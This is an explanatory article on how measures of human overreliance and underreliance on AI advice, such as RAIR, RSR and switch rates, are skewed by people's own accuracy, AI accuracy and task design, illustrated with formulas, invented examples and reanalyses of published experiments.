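# How AI accuracy, task difficulty and the choice of AI errors distort measures of overreliance and underreliance

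## What reliance rates count and how studies collect them

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. Researchers measure both in experiments by giving people a series of cases to decide, showing them an AI's recommendation for each, and counting how often they end up with the AI's answer. Researchers use the resulting percentages as evidence about explanations, interfaces and training, since a design that lowers the overreliance rate looks safer.

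*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 described misuse and disuse as opposite failures in the use of automation. The paper also separates reliance from trust. Trust is a state of mind, which researchers record with questionnaires, while reliance is an act. Reliance rates count only acts, so they may include cases where someone short of time follows a system that they do not much trust.

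### A typical experiment

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used the usual setup in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They asked 200 online participants to read hotel reviews and judge whether each was genuine or fake. The correct answers were known because crowd workers had written the fake reviews for an earlier dataset. The AI, a text classifier, labelled 86% of reviews correctly.

Each participant judged 16 reviews. They first answered alone and rated their confidence, then saw a line such as "the AI predicts that the review is fake" and could keep or change their answer. For half of the participants, the text also highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's decision. Every correct decision earned 12 cents on top of a base payment of 5.83 euros. Participants got feedback only on two practice reviews, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

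Three quantities describe an experiment of this kind. Unaided accuracy (h) is the share of cases a person gets right without seeing AI advice. AI accuracy (a) is the share of the study's cases on which the advice is correct. The switch rate (s) is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. In the hotel experiment, unaided accuracy was 55.5% for the participants who saw no highlighting. AI accuracy was 50%, well below the classifier's general accuracy of 86%, because the researchers picked eight reviews it had labelled correctly and eight it had labelled wrongly.

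### One-step and two-step designs

The hotel experiment has a two-step design, in which the person answers, sees the advice and may then revise the answer. Psychologists who study advice between humans use the same procedure and call it a judge-advisor system, where the judge is the person who makes the final decision. In a one-step design, the person sees the advice together with the case and answers once. One reason to test this design is that many real decision-support tools work this way.

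A one-step study does not record what the person would have answered alone. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) make this their main criticism of older research, because a single assisted answer cannot show whether the person relied on the AI or would have given the same answer without it. An experimenter can estimate the average h for the task by adding a separate group that works without AI, but this does not show whether a given participant would have got a given case right alone.

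The two-step design records people's own answers before they see the AI's advice, but answering first may change how they treat that advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used both designs in one experiment with 199 participants. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and chose a low-carbohydrate ingredient with a similar taste to replace the one highest in carbohydrates. One group saw the AI's suggestions from the start. Another group chose first, then saw the suggestions and could change their choice.

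The researchers treated this second arrangement as a "cognitive forcing function", a device for making people think harder about advice. They tested two others, a 30-second wait before the advice appeared and a button that participants had to press to see it. Together, the three forcing designs produced less overreliance than the designs that showed the advice immediately. Because this comparison pools all three, it does not isolate the effect of answering first. It is still a reason to be careful when comparing rates from one-step and two-step studies, even when the people and cases are similar.

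### The eight outcomes and the four rates

In a two-step study, the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, so each case has eight possible outcomes. The table below gives each outcome a three-letter code, with R for right and W for wrong, in the order first answer, advice, final answer. For example, RWW means the person was right at first, the AI was wrong, and the person's final answer was wrong.

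"Counted" means the outcome is in both the numerator and the denominator of the rate. "Base" means it is only in the denominator, and a dash means it is in neither. The last column gives figures for an invented participant who judges 20 hotel reviews.

| Code | First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | RAIR | RSR | Invented cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
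| WWW | wrong | wrong | wrong | counted | – | – | – | 2 |
| WWR | wrong | wrong | right | base | – | – | – | 0 |
| WRW | wrong | right | wrong | – | counted | base | – | 4 |
| WRR | wrong | right | right | – | base | counted | – | 2 |
| RWW | right | wrong | wrong | counted | – | – | base | 1 |
| RWR | right | wrong | right | base | – | – | counted | 2 |
| RRW | right | right | wrong | – | counted | – | – | 0 |
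| RRR | right | right | right | – | base | – | – | 9 |

The participant's first answers were right in 12 of the 20 cases, so h is 60%, and the AI was right in 15, so a is 75%. The four rates follow from the table:

- The overreliance rate is the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the person's final answer is the AI's answer. It equals (WWW + RWW) / (WWW + WWR + RWW + RWR), here 3/5, or 60%.
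- The underreliance rate is the share of cases with right AI advice in which the person's final answer differs from the AI's. It equals (WRW + RRW) / (WRW + WRR + RRW + RRR), here 4/15, or about 27%.
- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right AI advice in which the person switches to the AI's answer. It equals WRR / (WRR + WRW), here 2/6, or about 33%.
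- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong AI advice in which the person keeps the right answer. It equals RWR / (RWR + RWW), here 2/3, or about 67%.

High overreliance and underreliance rates are bad, while high RAIR and RSR are good. Together, the overreliance and underreliance rates use all 20 cases. RAIR and RSR use only the nine in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, and RSR uses only three of those. The person switched in three of the nine disagreements, so s is one third. Final accuracy, the share of cases the person gets right after seeing the AI's advice, was 13 of 20, or 65%, which is a little better than the person alone and worse than the AI alone.

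When a task has only two possible answers, a person and an AI that are both wrong must have given the same answer. The meal task offered about ten options in each of its two menus, so the person and the AI could give different wrong answers. A final answer may therefore be wrong without being the AI's, and a table that records only right and wrong overstates overreliance in the WWW and RWW rows. People can also switch from their own wrong answer to a different wrong answer from the AI, which counts toward the switch rate but not toward RAIR or RSR.

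### Where the measures come from

The overreliance and underreliance rates came first, and calculating them requires only the AI's correctness and the person's final decision. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as how often people agree with an AI when it is incorrect. Under this scheme, failing to correct a wrong prediction is overreliance, failing to accept a right one is underreliance, and everything else is appropriate reliance. The scheme works for both one-step and two-step data.

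Schemmer and colleagues objected to rates of this kind because a person who agrees with the AI may simply have held the same opinion already. In the invented example, three cases count as overreliance. In two of them, the participant had given the same wrong answer as the AI before seeing its advice. In the third, the advice led the participant to abandon a right answer. Schemmer and colleagues also argue that it matters ethically whether the AI led a person into an error or the person could not have solved the case alone either.

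To address this, they required a first answer before the advice and left out the four outcomes in which that answer matched the advice. They argue that when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, no one can observe whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. They also doubt that "reliance" is the right word when a person abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed. RAIR and RSR cover the remaining outcomes, and they report the two as a pair called the appropriateness of reliance. Wrong advice can settle a hesitant person on a wrong answer that they might otherwise have reconsidered, but the two measures miss this influence because they exclude cases where the first answer matched the advice.

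In the hotel experiment, the group without highlighting had a RAIR of 29.59% and an RSR of 71.87%. With highlighting, RAIR rose to 38.87% (p = 0.05), while RSR was 69.45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues took the first group's high RSR as an indication that people could recognise wrong advice and rely on themselves. This is doubtful, because the group seems to have kept its first answers about equally often whether the advice was good or bad. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 29.59% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and in 28.13% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

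The invented participant switches in one third of disagreements, whether the AI is right or wrong, and still earns an RSR of 67%. Someone who reads RSR alone can therefore mistake stubbornness for good judgement.

The older measure has a similar weakness when a study reports only one of its two rates. People who follow the AI less often, whether it is right or wrong, will overrely less and underrely more. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the forcing functions in the meal experiment reduced overreliance but also reduced reliance on correct predictions. Reporting only the overreliance rate would have shown the improvement and left out the second effect.

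### How common each measure is

In their review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) count what researchers report. They searched two databases for work from 2018 onwards, screened 729 results and kept 22 peer-reviewed experiments, most published between 2023 and 2025.

| Measure or design | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Overreliance rate | 13 |
| Underreliance rate | 8 |
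| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Agreement with the AI, over all decisions | 8 |
| Switch rate | 8 |
| Two-step design | 20 |
| One-step design | 4 |

The categories overlap, and two studies used both designs. The review left out experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these figures describe a selected set of studies and are weak evidence about research on AI advice in general. Raees and Papangelis assign ten of the studies to the older rates and ten to the newer pair. The other two studies follow Cabitza and colleagues, who in 2023 proposed a third scheme that names all eight outcomes and compares some of them using odds ratios.

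Overreliance gets more attention than underreliance, which the reviewers consider a gap in the research. Two-step designs are common partly because RAIR and RSR require a participant's first answer. But many studies that report the older rates also collected first answers, so they could have reported RAIR and RSR too.

Newer work uses more than one approach. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses the same RAIR and RSR definitions, and again uses genuine and deceptive reviews and collects a second judgement after the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) splits its trials by whether the AI was correct, as the older rates do. When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% of trials with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

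Researchers haven't settled on a vocabulary either. Schemmer and colleagues use "over-reliance" only for the RWW outcome, so the invented participant overrelied once by their definition and three times by the older one. Other authors change the denominator. The overreliance formula in the appendix to the 2026 review, for example, divides by all initial disagreements. Readers have to find out which cases an overreliance figure in an abstract includes before comparing it with another.

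Even when two studies define reliance rates identically, a difference between their results does not show whether the people behaved differently or the cases and the AI differed. Suppose a second experiment reports an overreliance rate of 40%, compared with 60% in the example above. Its participants may have been warier of the AI. They may also have known more about hotel reviews and so, before seeing any advice, correctly judged more of the cases the AI got wrong. Or the AI may have erred on cases that anyone could judge.

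## How the person's own accuracy enters the rates

An overreliance rate includes wrong answers that the person would have given without AI. The person's unaided accuracy determines how many, so two people who treat advice the same way can get very different rates.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. It assumes that the task has two possible answers, such as genuine or fake, and that human and AI errors are independent, so the person is right in a share h of cases whether or not the AI is right. If people and the AI tend to fail on the same cases, overreliance rates are higher than in this model and underreliance rates are lower.

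### A participant who ignores the AI

Suppose a participant judges every hotel review without seeing the AI's advice, with accuracy h. When the AI is wrong, the participant is also wrong in a share 1 − h of the cases. Because there are only two possible answers, the participant's wrong answer matches the AI's, and the case counts as overreliance. When the AI is right, the participant is again wrong in a share 1 − h of the cases. These answers differ from the AI's, so the cases count as underreliance.

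Both rates therefore equal 1 − h. A participant who gets 60% of reviews right has an overreliance rate of 40% and an underreliance rate of 40% without having seen any advice. This participant has neither followed bad advice nor rejected good advice, although someone reading these figures might conclude both.

### Adding a fixed rate of switching

Now suppose the participant does look at the advice. When their initial answer differs from the AI's, they switch to the AI's answer in a share s of cases, and s is the same whether the advice is right or wrong. When the two answers agree, the participant keeps theirs.

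Among the cases where the AI is wrong:

- In a share 1 − h, the first answer is wrong too. It matches the AI's answer, the person keeps it, and the case counts as overreliance.
- In a share h, the first answer is right, so the two disagree. The person switches in a share s of these cases, which adds h·s.

**Overreliance rate = (1 − h) + h·s**

Among the cases where the AI is right:

- In a share h, the first answer is right too, and the person keeps it. None of these cases count as underreliance.
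- In a share 1 − h, the first answer is wrong, so the two disagree. The person keeps the wrong answer in a share 1 − s of these cases.

**Underreliance rate = (1 − h)(1 − s)**

The table applies the formulas to people who all switch in 30% of disagreements (s = 0.3).

| Unaided accuracy (h) | Wrong without the AI (1 − h) | Wrong because of a switch (h·s) | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate |
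|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 15% | 65% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 18% | 58% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 21% | 51% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 24% | 44% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 27% | 37% | 7% |

At h = 0.9 the overreliance rate is 37% and the underreliance rate is 7%. At h = 0.6 they are 58% and 28%. The less accurate person looks both more overreliant and more underreliant, although both people have the same disposition to switch. The more accurate person would have to switch in 53% of disagreements to reach an overreliance rate of 58%. The third column rises as the overreliance rate falls. More accurate people have more right answers to lose, so wrong advice causes more of their errors.

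In this model, the overreliance rate minus the underreliance rate equals s, whatever the value of h. The difference is 30 points in every row of the table, and it is zero for the participant who ignores the AI. Readers can therefore learn something about switching from a study that reports both rates, even if it never recorded a first answer, but not from one that reports only overreliance.

Comparing two groups within one experiment removes part of the problem, because random assignment gives both groups about the same h, but the size of the difference between their rates still depends on h. Suppose an explanation raises s from 0.3 to 0.5. At h = 0.6, overreliance rises by 12 percentage points and underreliance falls by 8. At h = 0.9, overreliance rises by 18 points and underreliance falls by only 2. The same change in behaviour would look like a reasonable trade-off at h = 0.6 and a bad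 one at h = 0.9.

### Tasks with more than two answers

With more than two options, a person and an AI that are both wrong will often have chosen different wrong answers. If there are k options and wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, the two choose the same one in 1/(k − 1) of the cases where both are wrong. A participant who ignores the AI then has an overreliance rate of q = (1 − h)/(k − 1), and one who switches to the AI's answer in a share s of disagreements has a rate of q + (1 − q)s.

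With four options and s = 0.3, the overreliance rate is 39% at h = 0.6 and 32% at h = 0.9, so the gap shrinks from 21 points to 7. With a thousand options, both rates are about 30%, which is s. Fok and Weld (2023) make this point in *In Search of Verifiability* about an image task with 1,000 classes. The chance that the person and the AI choose the same wrong class in that task is about 1 in 5,500, which is negligible. Their footnote puts it below one in a million, but that is the chance that both choose one particular wrong class, not any of the 999.

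Adding answer options does not lower the underreliance rate, because every wrong answer differs from the AI's right one. The rate stays at 28% for the less accurate person and 7% for the more accurate one. The improvement in overreliance also disappears if the researchers record only whether each answer was right or wrong. Real errors are also rarely spread evenly across the wrong options. The person and the AI may both confuse the same two similar-looking bird species, so coincidental agreement is probably more common than 1/(k − 1).

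### What recording a first answer removes

RAIR and RSR count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. In the model, the person switches to the AI's answer in the same share s of these cases whether the advice is right or wrong, so RAIR = s and RSR = 1 − s. Neither rate depends on the person's unaided accuracy, regardless of the number of options.

The hotel experiment illustrates roughly how much this removes. Participants in the group without highlighting were 55.5% accurate unaided and switched in roughly 29% of disagreements. If errors were independent, the formulas would give an overreliance rate of about 61%, of which 44.5 percentage points would have occurred without any AI.

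*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also restrict reliance to disagreements, and the latter calls s the "switch fraction". *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance itself as s, the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own.

A measure can leave out agreements and still depend on h. *Knowing About Knowing* also defines accuracy with initial disagreement, the share of disagreements in which the final answer is right, and Raees and Papangelis found it in five of their 22 studies. With an AI that is right in 75% of cases and s = 0.3, this measure is 60% for a person with h = 0.9 and 43% for a person with h = 0.6. A more accurate person starts with the right answer in more of the disagreements, so the answers they keep are more often right.

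### Which cases the first answer selects

RAIR and RSR equal s and 1 − s only if people switch equally often on every kind of case. They probably don't, and which cases count towards each measure depends on whether the person's first answer was right. A skilled person makes few first errors, mostly on hard cases, so their RAIR mainly reflects how they behave on hard cases. A less skilled person also makes errors on easy cases, so their RAIR reflects those too.

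Two hypothetical participants both switch to the AI's answer in 10% of disagreements on easy cases, where they feel sure, and in 50% on hard cases. Half of the cases are easy, and the AI is equally accurate on both kinds.

| | More accurate participant | Less accurate participant |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right, easy cases | 100% | 80% |
| First answers right, hard cases | 80% | 40% |
| Unaided accuracy (h) | 90% | 60% |
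| RAIR | 50% | 40% |
| RSR | 72% | 77% |

The more accurate participant looks readier to follow the AI on both measures. This person also switches in 50% of disagreements when the advice is right and in 28% when it is wrong. Within hard cases, however, they switch equally often to right and wrong advice, and the same is true within easy cases. The gap therefore reflects their ability to tell when they are unsure of themselves, which is useful but different from being able to judge the AI.

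In the experiment by Casolin and colleagues, 274 people identified birds in 12 photographs with the help of an AI that was right about seven of them. The group that saw no explanations had a RAIR of 41.1% and an RSR of 88.8%, meaning they switched in 41% of cases when the AI was right and they were wrong, but in only 11% when the AI was wrong and they were right. A single s, which fits the hotel experiment well, cannot produce this difference. Participants had reference images, so they may have been able to see when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They may also have been less sure of their first answers when those were wrong. RAIR and RSR cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

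Casolin and colleagues also rated how hard each photograph was to make out. Averaged across the experimental groups, more accurate participants had a higher RAIR on the harder photographs than on the easier ones, by between 1.2 and 15.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Their RSR was also higher on the harder photographs, by between 0.3 and 12.1 points, whereas the invented rule would have lowered it. The analysis was exploratory and had few cases per person, so the directions are uncertain, but it suggests that both measures can change with the cases even when the people are the same.

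Unaided accuracy can also affect the rates when researchers pool everyone's cases, because people who make more first errors contribute more cases to RAIR and so have more influence on it. Casolin and colleagues give an example in which one participant never switches and another always does. Pooled RAIR is 50% if each makes one first error, but 67% if the second participant makes two. They therefore calculate RAIR and RSR for each participant and take the mean.

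A rate can't be calculated for a participant who has no cases to count. When a participant's first answers matched the AI's on every trial, Casolin and colleagues set both measures to 50%, which they regard as neutral. Suppose researchers apply the same rule to anyone whose first answers were right on all seven photographs where the AI's advice was right. This group would include nearly half of participants with h = 0.9 and 3% of those with h = 0.6. If everyone switches in 30% of disagreements, the mean RAIR would be about 40% for the more accurate participants and 31% for the less accurate ones.

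### Answering first, and the cases left out

Asking people for a first answer may also change s. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) studies one-step decisions partly because people may anchor on their initial guess. A switch rate from a two-step experiment may therefore be too low for a workplace where people see the advice from the start.

There is little direct evidence on this. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which participants judged whether a defendant would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's recommendation together with the question, while the other answered first and then revised. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or error rates. Guo and colleagues found that the groups differed in the best score they could have reached, and they suggest reconsidering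 the conclusion that the groups were similar. Equal accuracy is also weak evidence of equal reliance, because switching more often barely changes final accuracy when the AI is about as accurate as the person.

A separate group without AI, like the one in a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, avoids this anchoring.

Leaving out initial agreements also discards a lot of data, especially for accurate people. With an AI that is right in 75% of cases, a person with h = 0.9 initially agrees with it in 70% of cases, and a person with h = 0.6 in 55%. The AI is right in a quarter of the more accurate person's disagreements and two thirds of the less accurate person's. If neither can tell good advice from bad, the more accurate person should always keep their own answer and the less accurate person should always switch. So even a perfect measurement of s does not show whether someone relied on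 the AI too much, because that depends on how accurate the person is compared with the AI.

### Judging reliance by the outcome

Fok and Weld object to any measure of what they call outcome-graded reliance, which judges reliance right or wrong by how each case turned out. They first argue that no one can know whether reliance was appropriate until the outcome is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment then happened to fail.

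They also describe two loan applications with identical details and the same AI recommendation, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Outcome grading counts following the AI as right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. In another example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. It is sensible for the person to follow the AI when unsure, but doing so counts as overreliance in the rare case where the AI is wrong.

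Under the formulas, bad luck does not even out over many cases. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person has no way to tell when it is wrong, the best policy is to always follow it. Then s = 1, and the overreliance rate is 100%, the worst possible score, whatever the person's own accuracy.

Guo and colleagues describe a related contradiction. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed the advice too little. Yet researchers who apply the usual definitions to such results have found that overreliance was the main source of lost performance. The model can produce a similar conflict. With h = 0.6, s = 0.3 and an AI that is right in 90% of cases, final accuracy is 69%. This person should follow the AI far more, but has an overreliance rate of 58% and an underreliance rate of 28%.

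Fok and Weld instead propose strategy-graded reliance, under which reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice when the AI can be expected to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise. The expectation may come from past performance or from features of the case. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it fails there. The expectation can also come from the recommendation itself, as when someone who knows that an AI rarely gives false positives checks only its negative answers.

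Another example from Fok and Weld shows that good outcome-graded rates can hide large differences in skill. On the task with 1,000 image classes, Avery alone is right in 80% of cases and Blake in 50%. The AI is right in only 10%, but its explanations let both people see exactly when it is right. They accept its right answers and solve the rest themselves, so both have almost perfect overreliance and underreliance rates. Yet Avery gets 82% of cases right and Blake 55%. Fok and Weld conclude that the joint performance of the human and AI is the better target.

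Strategy grading is difficult in practice because researchers must work out what the person should have expected. Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the AI and the person are to be right, given everything on the screen. When the cases are texts or detailed profiles, almost every one is unique, so researchers cannot estimate these chances from repeated examples. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats the observed results as the true probabilities. The ideal decision-maker then in effect knows the answer to each unique case, which amounts to outcome grading. The team checked its conclusions with a second method that groups similar cases, which avoids this problem but depends on how the researchers form the groups.

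Shortly before Fok and Weld's paper, Schemmer and colleagues defended judging reliance case by case. They accept that if an AI's errors are random, people should always follow it when it is better on average than they are and never when it is worse. But they argue that many errors are systematic and that a person may be able to recognise those. Someone who evaluates each case can then do better than they or the AI would alone, and the outcome of a case is evidence of whether they succeeded.

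Including the 1 − h share in an overreliance rate can also be defended by the human's role. Schoeffer and colleagues note that policymakers often want a human in the loop as a last line of defence against AI failures. For that purpose, it matters whether a wrong recommendation got through, and it matters little whether the person would have made the same mistake alone. An overreliance rate that includes the 1 − h share directly measures how often wrong recommendations get through, while RAIR and RSR do not. However, it shows how well the safeguard works and little about anyone's disposition to rely on the AI.

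Outcome-based data can also show when an apparent improvement has nothing to do with judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. The paper tests whether the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI differed between right and wrong advice, and finds no measurable difference (p = 0.387). It warns against reading the gains as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

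The disagreement depends on whether participants could notice that the AI was wrong. Fok and Weld describe a maze task in which the AI marks a path to the exit. Anyone can trace the path and see whether it crosses a wall, so accepting a wrong one is a failure to check. Whether a defendant will be re-arrested, however, depends partly on events that nobody can see in the file. A 40% overreliance rate on the mazes would be a reason to worry about the participants, but careful people following a good AI could easily have a higher rate on re-arrest predictions.

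## How the AI's accuracy enters the rates

A more accurate AI does not by itself change either reliance rate. Take a person with h = 0.6 who switches in 30% of disagreements. This person has an overreliance rate of 58% and an underreliance rate of 28%, whether the AI is right in 50% or 95% of cases. AI accuracy (a) appears in neither formula because the first rate covers only cases with wrong advice and the second only cases with right advice. Improving the AI moves cases from the first group to the second, but the person treats each group as before. RAIR and RSR do not change either.

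This holds as long as the person's habits stay fixed and the AI's remaining errors fall on the same kinds of cases. Even then, the AI's accuracy, a, affects any score that mixes cases with right and wrong advice. The person's habits should also change as the AI improves, because a sensible person follows a better AI more often, which raises the overreliance rate.

### Final accuracy and other combined scores

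On a task with two options, people end up with the right answer if they accept right advice or reject wrong advice. Final accuracy is therefore an average of two success rates, weighted by how often the AI is right and wrong:

**Final accuracy = a(1 − underreliance rate) + (1 − a)(1 − overreliance rate)**

The table shows a person whose underreliance rate is always 10% and whose overreliance rate is always 50%.

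| AI accuracy (a) | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Final accuracy | Compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% of cases | 25% of cases | 70% | +20 points |
| 0.8 | 72% | 10% | 82% | +2 points |
| 0.95 | 85.5% | 2.5% | 88% | −7 points |

Final accuracy rises by 18 points although the person's behaviour stays the same. The last column matters for studies of complementarity, which test whether a human and an AI together are more accurate than the AI alone. With this person, final accuracy is higher than the AI's own accuracy if a is below about 83% and lower if a is above that. Two teams whose AIs differ in accuracy could therefore observe identical behaviour and reach opposite conclusions about whether human review helps.

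With more than two options, the formula overstates final accuracy, because someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer may still choose another wrong one.

For the person with a fixed switch rate, the formula simplifies to h + s(a − h). Final accuracy then lies between the person's accuracy and the AI's, and s determines how close it is to the AI's. Ibrahim and colleagues note that some studies measure neither overreliance nor underreliance and test only whether people do better with the AI than without it. On this test, a person with h = 0.6 and s = 0.3 loses 3 percentage points with an AI that is right in half of the cases and gains 6 with one that is right in 80%. Neither result reflects the person's judgement, since this person cannot tell good advice from bad.

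The share of all cases in which the final answer matches the AI's also depends on a. For the same person, it rises from 65% when a is 0.5 to 71% when a is 0.95, because people agree with right advice more often than wrong advice even when they ignore it.

In *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, Tajima (2026) simulates nurses' error rate as reliance × (1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy and reliance itself rises with a. For a novice facing a complex task, the predicted error rate is about 41% at a = 0.5 and 26% at a = 0.7, and it falls below 10% only when a reaches about 0.89. Tajima based the link between accuracy and reliance on experiments in which laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates, and describes the thresholds as illustrative.

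The formula uses the same reliance value for right and wrong advice, and it leaves out errors from rejecting right advice. At a = 0.95, the final answer of the person in the table matches the AI's in 88% of cases, so the formula predicts errors in 0.88 × 5%, or 4.4%, of cases. The true error rate is 12%, mostly because the person rejected right advice. A threshold calculated with this formula may therefore be too low for people who are reluctant to accept advice.

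### What one rate of following allows

Researchers sometimes report how often people followed the AI without splitting the cases by whether the AI was right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) shows that this rate indicates little about accuracy. In the pilot study, participants decided on 12 loan applications with AI advice that was right for eight and wrong for four.

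Suppose the AI's advice is right on eight of 12 applications and a participant follows it on eight, so AI accuracy and the rate of following are both 66.7%. If the participant follows all the right advice, they override all four errors and get every application right. If they instead override four pieces of right advice, they follow all four errors and get only four applications right. Final accuracy can range from 33.3% to 100%.

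Schoeffer and colleagues work out the range of possible final accuracy for any two-option task. Final accuracy equals the AI's accuracy, a, plus the share of cases in which the person overrides wrong advice, minus the share in which they override right advice. If the person follows the AI in a share f of cases, final accuracy must lie between |a + f − 1| and 1 − |a − f|. With a = 66.7% and f = 90%, the range is 56.7% to 76.7%. Jakubik and colleagues give 43.3% to 77.7% for this case, which appears to be a mistake, since overriding 10% of the advice can move accuracy by at most 10 points from the AI's 66.7%.

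Schoeffer and colleagues also calculate the expected accuracy of someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong. This person follows the same share f of right and wrong advice, so it is a·f + (1 − a)(1 − f), where a is the AI's accuracy.

| Advice followed (f) | Possible accuracy, a = 70% | Expected if unable to tell, a = 70% | Possible accuracy, a = 90% | Expected if unable to tell, a = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
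| 20% | 10–50% | 38% | 10–30% | 26% |
| 40% | 10–70% | 46% | 30–50% | 42% |
| 70% | 40–100% | 58% | 60–80% | 66% |
| 90% | 60–80% | 66% | 80–100% | 82% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 90% |

The more accurate an AI is, the less a person can improve on its advice by using their own judgement. To outperform an AI that is right in 70% of cases, a person must follow more than 40% of its advice, and this threshold rises to 80% for an AI that is right in 90% of cases.

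The same final accuracy can also come from opposite behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues describe two hypothetical explanations for an AI with 70% accuracy, both of which raise final accuracy from 50% to 60%. The first reduces how often the person follows the AI from 50% to 30% of cases, and every recommendation the person still follows is correct. The second increases following to 90%, and every recommendation the person overrides is correct. Measured by final accuracy alone, the two explanations would look equally good.

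### Whether following should match accuracy

A person can get every case right only if they follow the AI as often as it is right (f = a). Schoeffer and colleagues therefore define overreliance, in this overall sense, as following the AI more often than it is right, and underreliance as following it less often. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists this definition of overreliance as one of three criteria in use for excessive reliance. By the second, reliance is excessive if people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The third makes the same comparison, but counts wrong suggestions only where the user would have been right without the AI, and right suggestions only where the user would have been wrong without it.

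Matching f to a is a poor target for anyone who can't identify the AI's errors. Someone who follows a random 70% of the advice from an AI with 70% accuracy can expect to get 58% of cases right. Following all of the advice would raise that to 70%, but the first criterion would count it as overreliance.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021), re-analysed by Schoeffer and colleagues, illustrates the problem. The AI was right in about 67% of cases, and participants who saw static explanations followed it in 86%. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that these participants overrelied. But the participants overrode right advice in 10.0% of all cases and wrong advice in only 4.1%, which left their final accuracy at 61.5%. They would have scored about six points higher by following all the advice, so given how poorly they chose which advice to override, they followed the AI too little.

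Raees and Papangelis would not call following everything appropriate either. They argue that people who accept all the advice of a highly accurate system may perform well, but are merely complying with it. They reserve "appropriate" for people who can tell right advice from wrong, which is reasonable. But on tasks where nobody can tell, this definition means that nobody can rely appropriately, and even the best available policy counts as a failure.

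Schoeffer and colleagues propose a measure, Q, to separate how well people follow an AI from how much they follow it. Q is a person's position within the possible range of accuracy, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. They say that AI accuracy does not influence Q, which would make it suitable for comparing studies. But if a person cannot tell right advice from wrong and follows the AI more often than it is right, their expected Q is 1 − a, where a is the AI's accuracy. This is 0.3 with an AI that is right in 70% of cases and 0.1 with one that is right in 90%.

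Q was 0.29 with static explanations in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. It was 0.53 without explanations in a second experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues analyse, where the AI was right in 57% of cases. Choosing at random would have given a Q of about 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.43 in the second. Participants in the second experiment did choose better, but about 0.1 of the 0.24 difference in Q comes from the difference in AI accuracy.

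A person can also look skilled through luck. If they follow nine out of ten recommendations and override one at random, they beat the AI whenever the overridden recommendation is wrong. This happens 30% of the time if the AI gets seven of the ten right, and 10% of the time if it gets nine right.

### How much a person should follow a better AI

Advice can only change the final answer when it conflicts with the person's own, so what matters is how often the AI is right in disagreements. On a two-option task, exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree. If their errors are independent:

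- The AI is right and the person is wrong in a(1 − h) of all cases.
- The person is right and the AI is wrong in h(1 − a) of all cases.

Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the chance that the AI is right, given a disagreement:

**p = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]**

For a person with h = 0.7 and an AI with a = 0.8, only the AI is right in 24 cases out of 100, and only the person is right in 14. They therefore disagree in 38 cases, and the AI is right in 63% of those. The AI is right in 39% of disagreements when a = 0.6 and in 89% when a = 0.95.

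The chance passes 50% when the AI becomes more accurate than the person. Someone who can't judge individual cases should therefore never switch when a = 0.6 and always switch when a = 0.8 or 0.95. Their overreliance rate jumps from 30% to 100% as the AI improves, while their final accuracy rises from 70% to 80% and then 95%.

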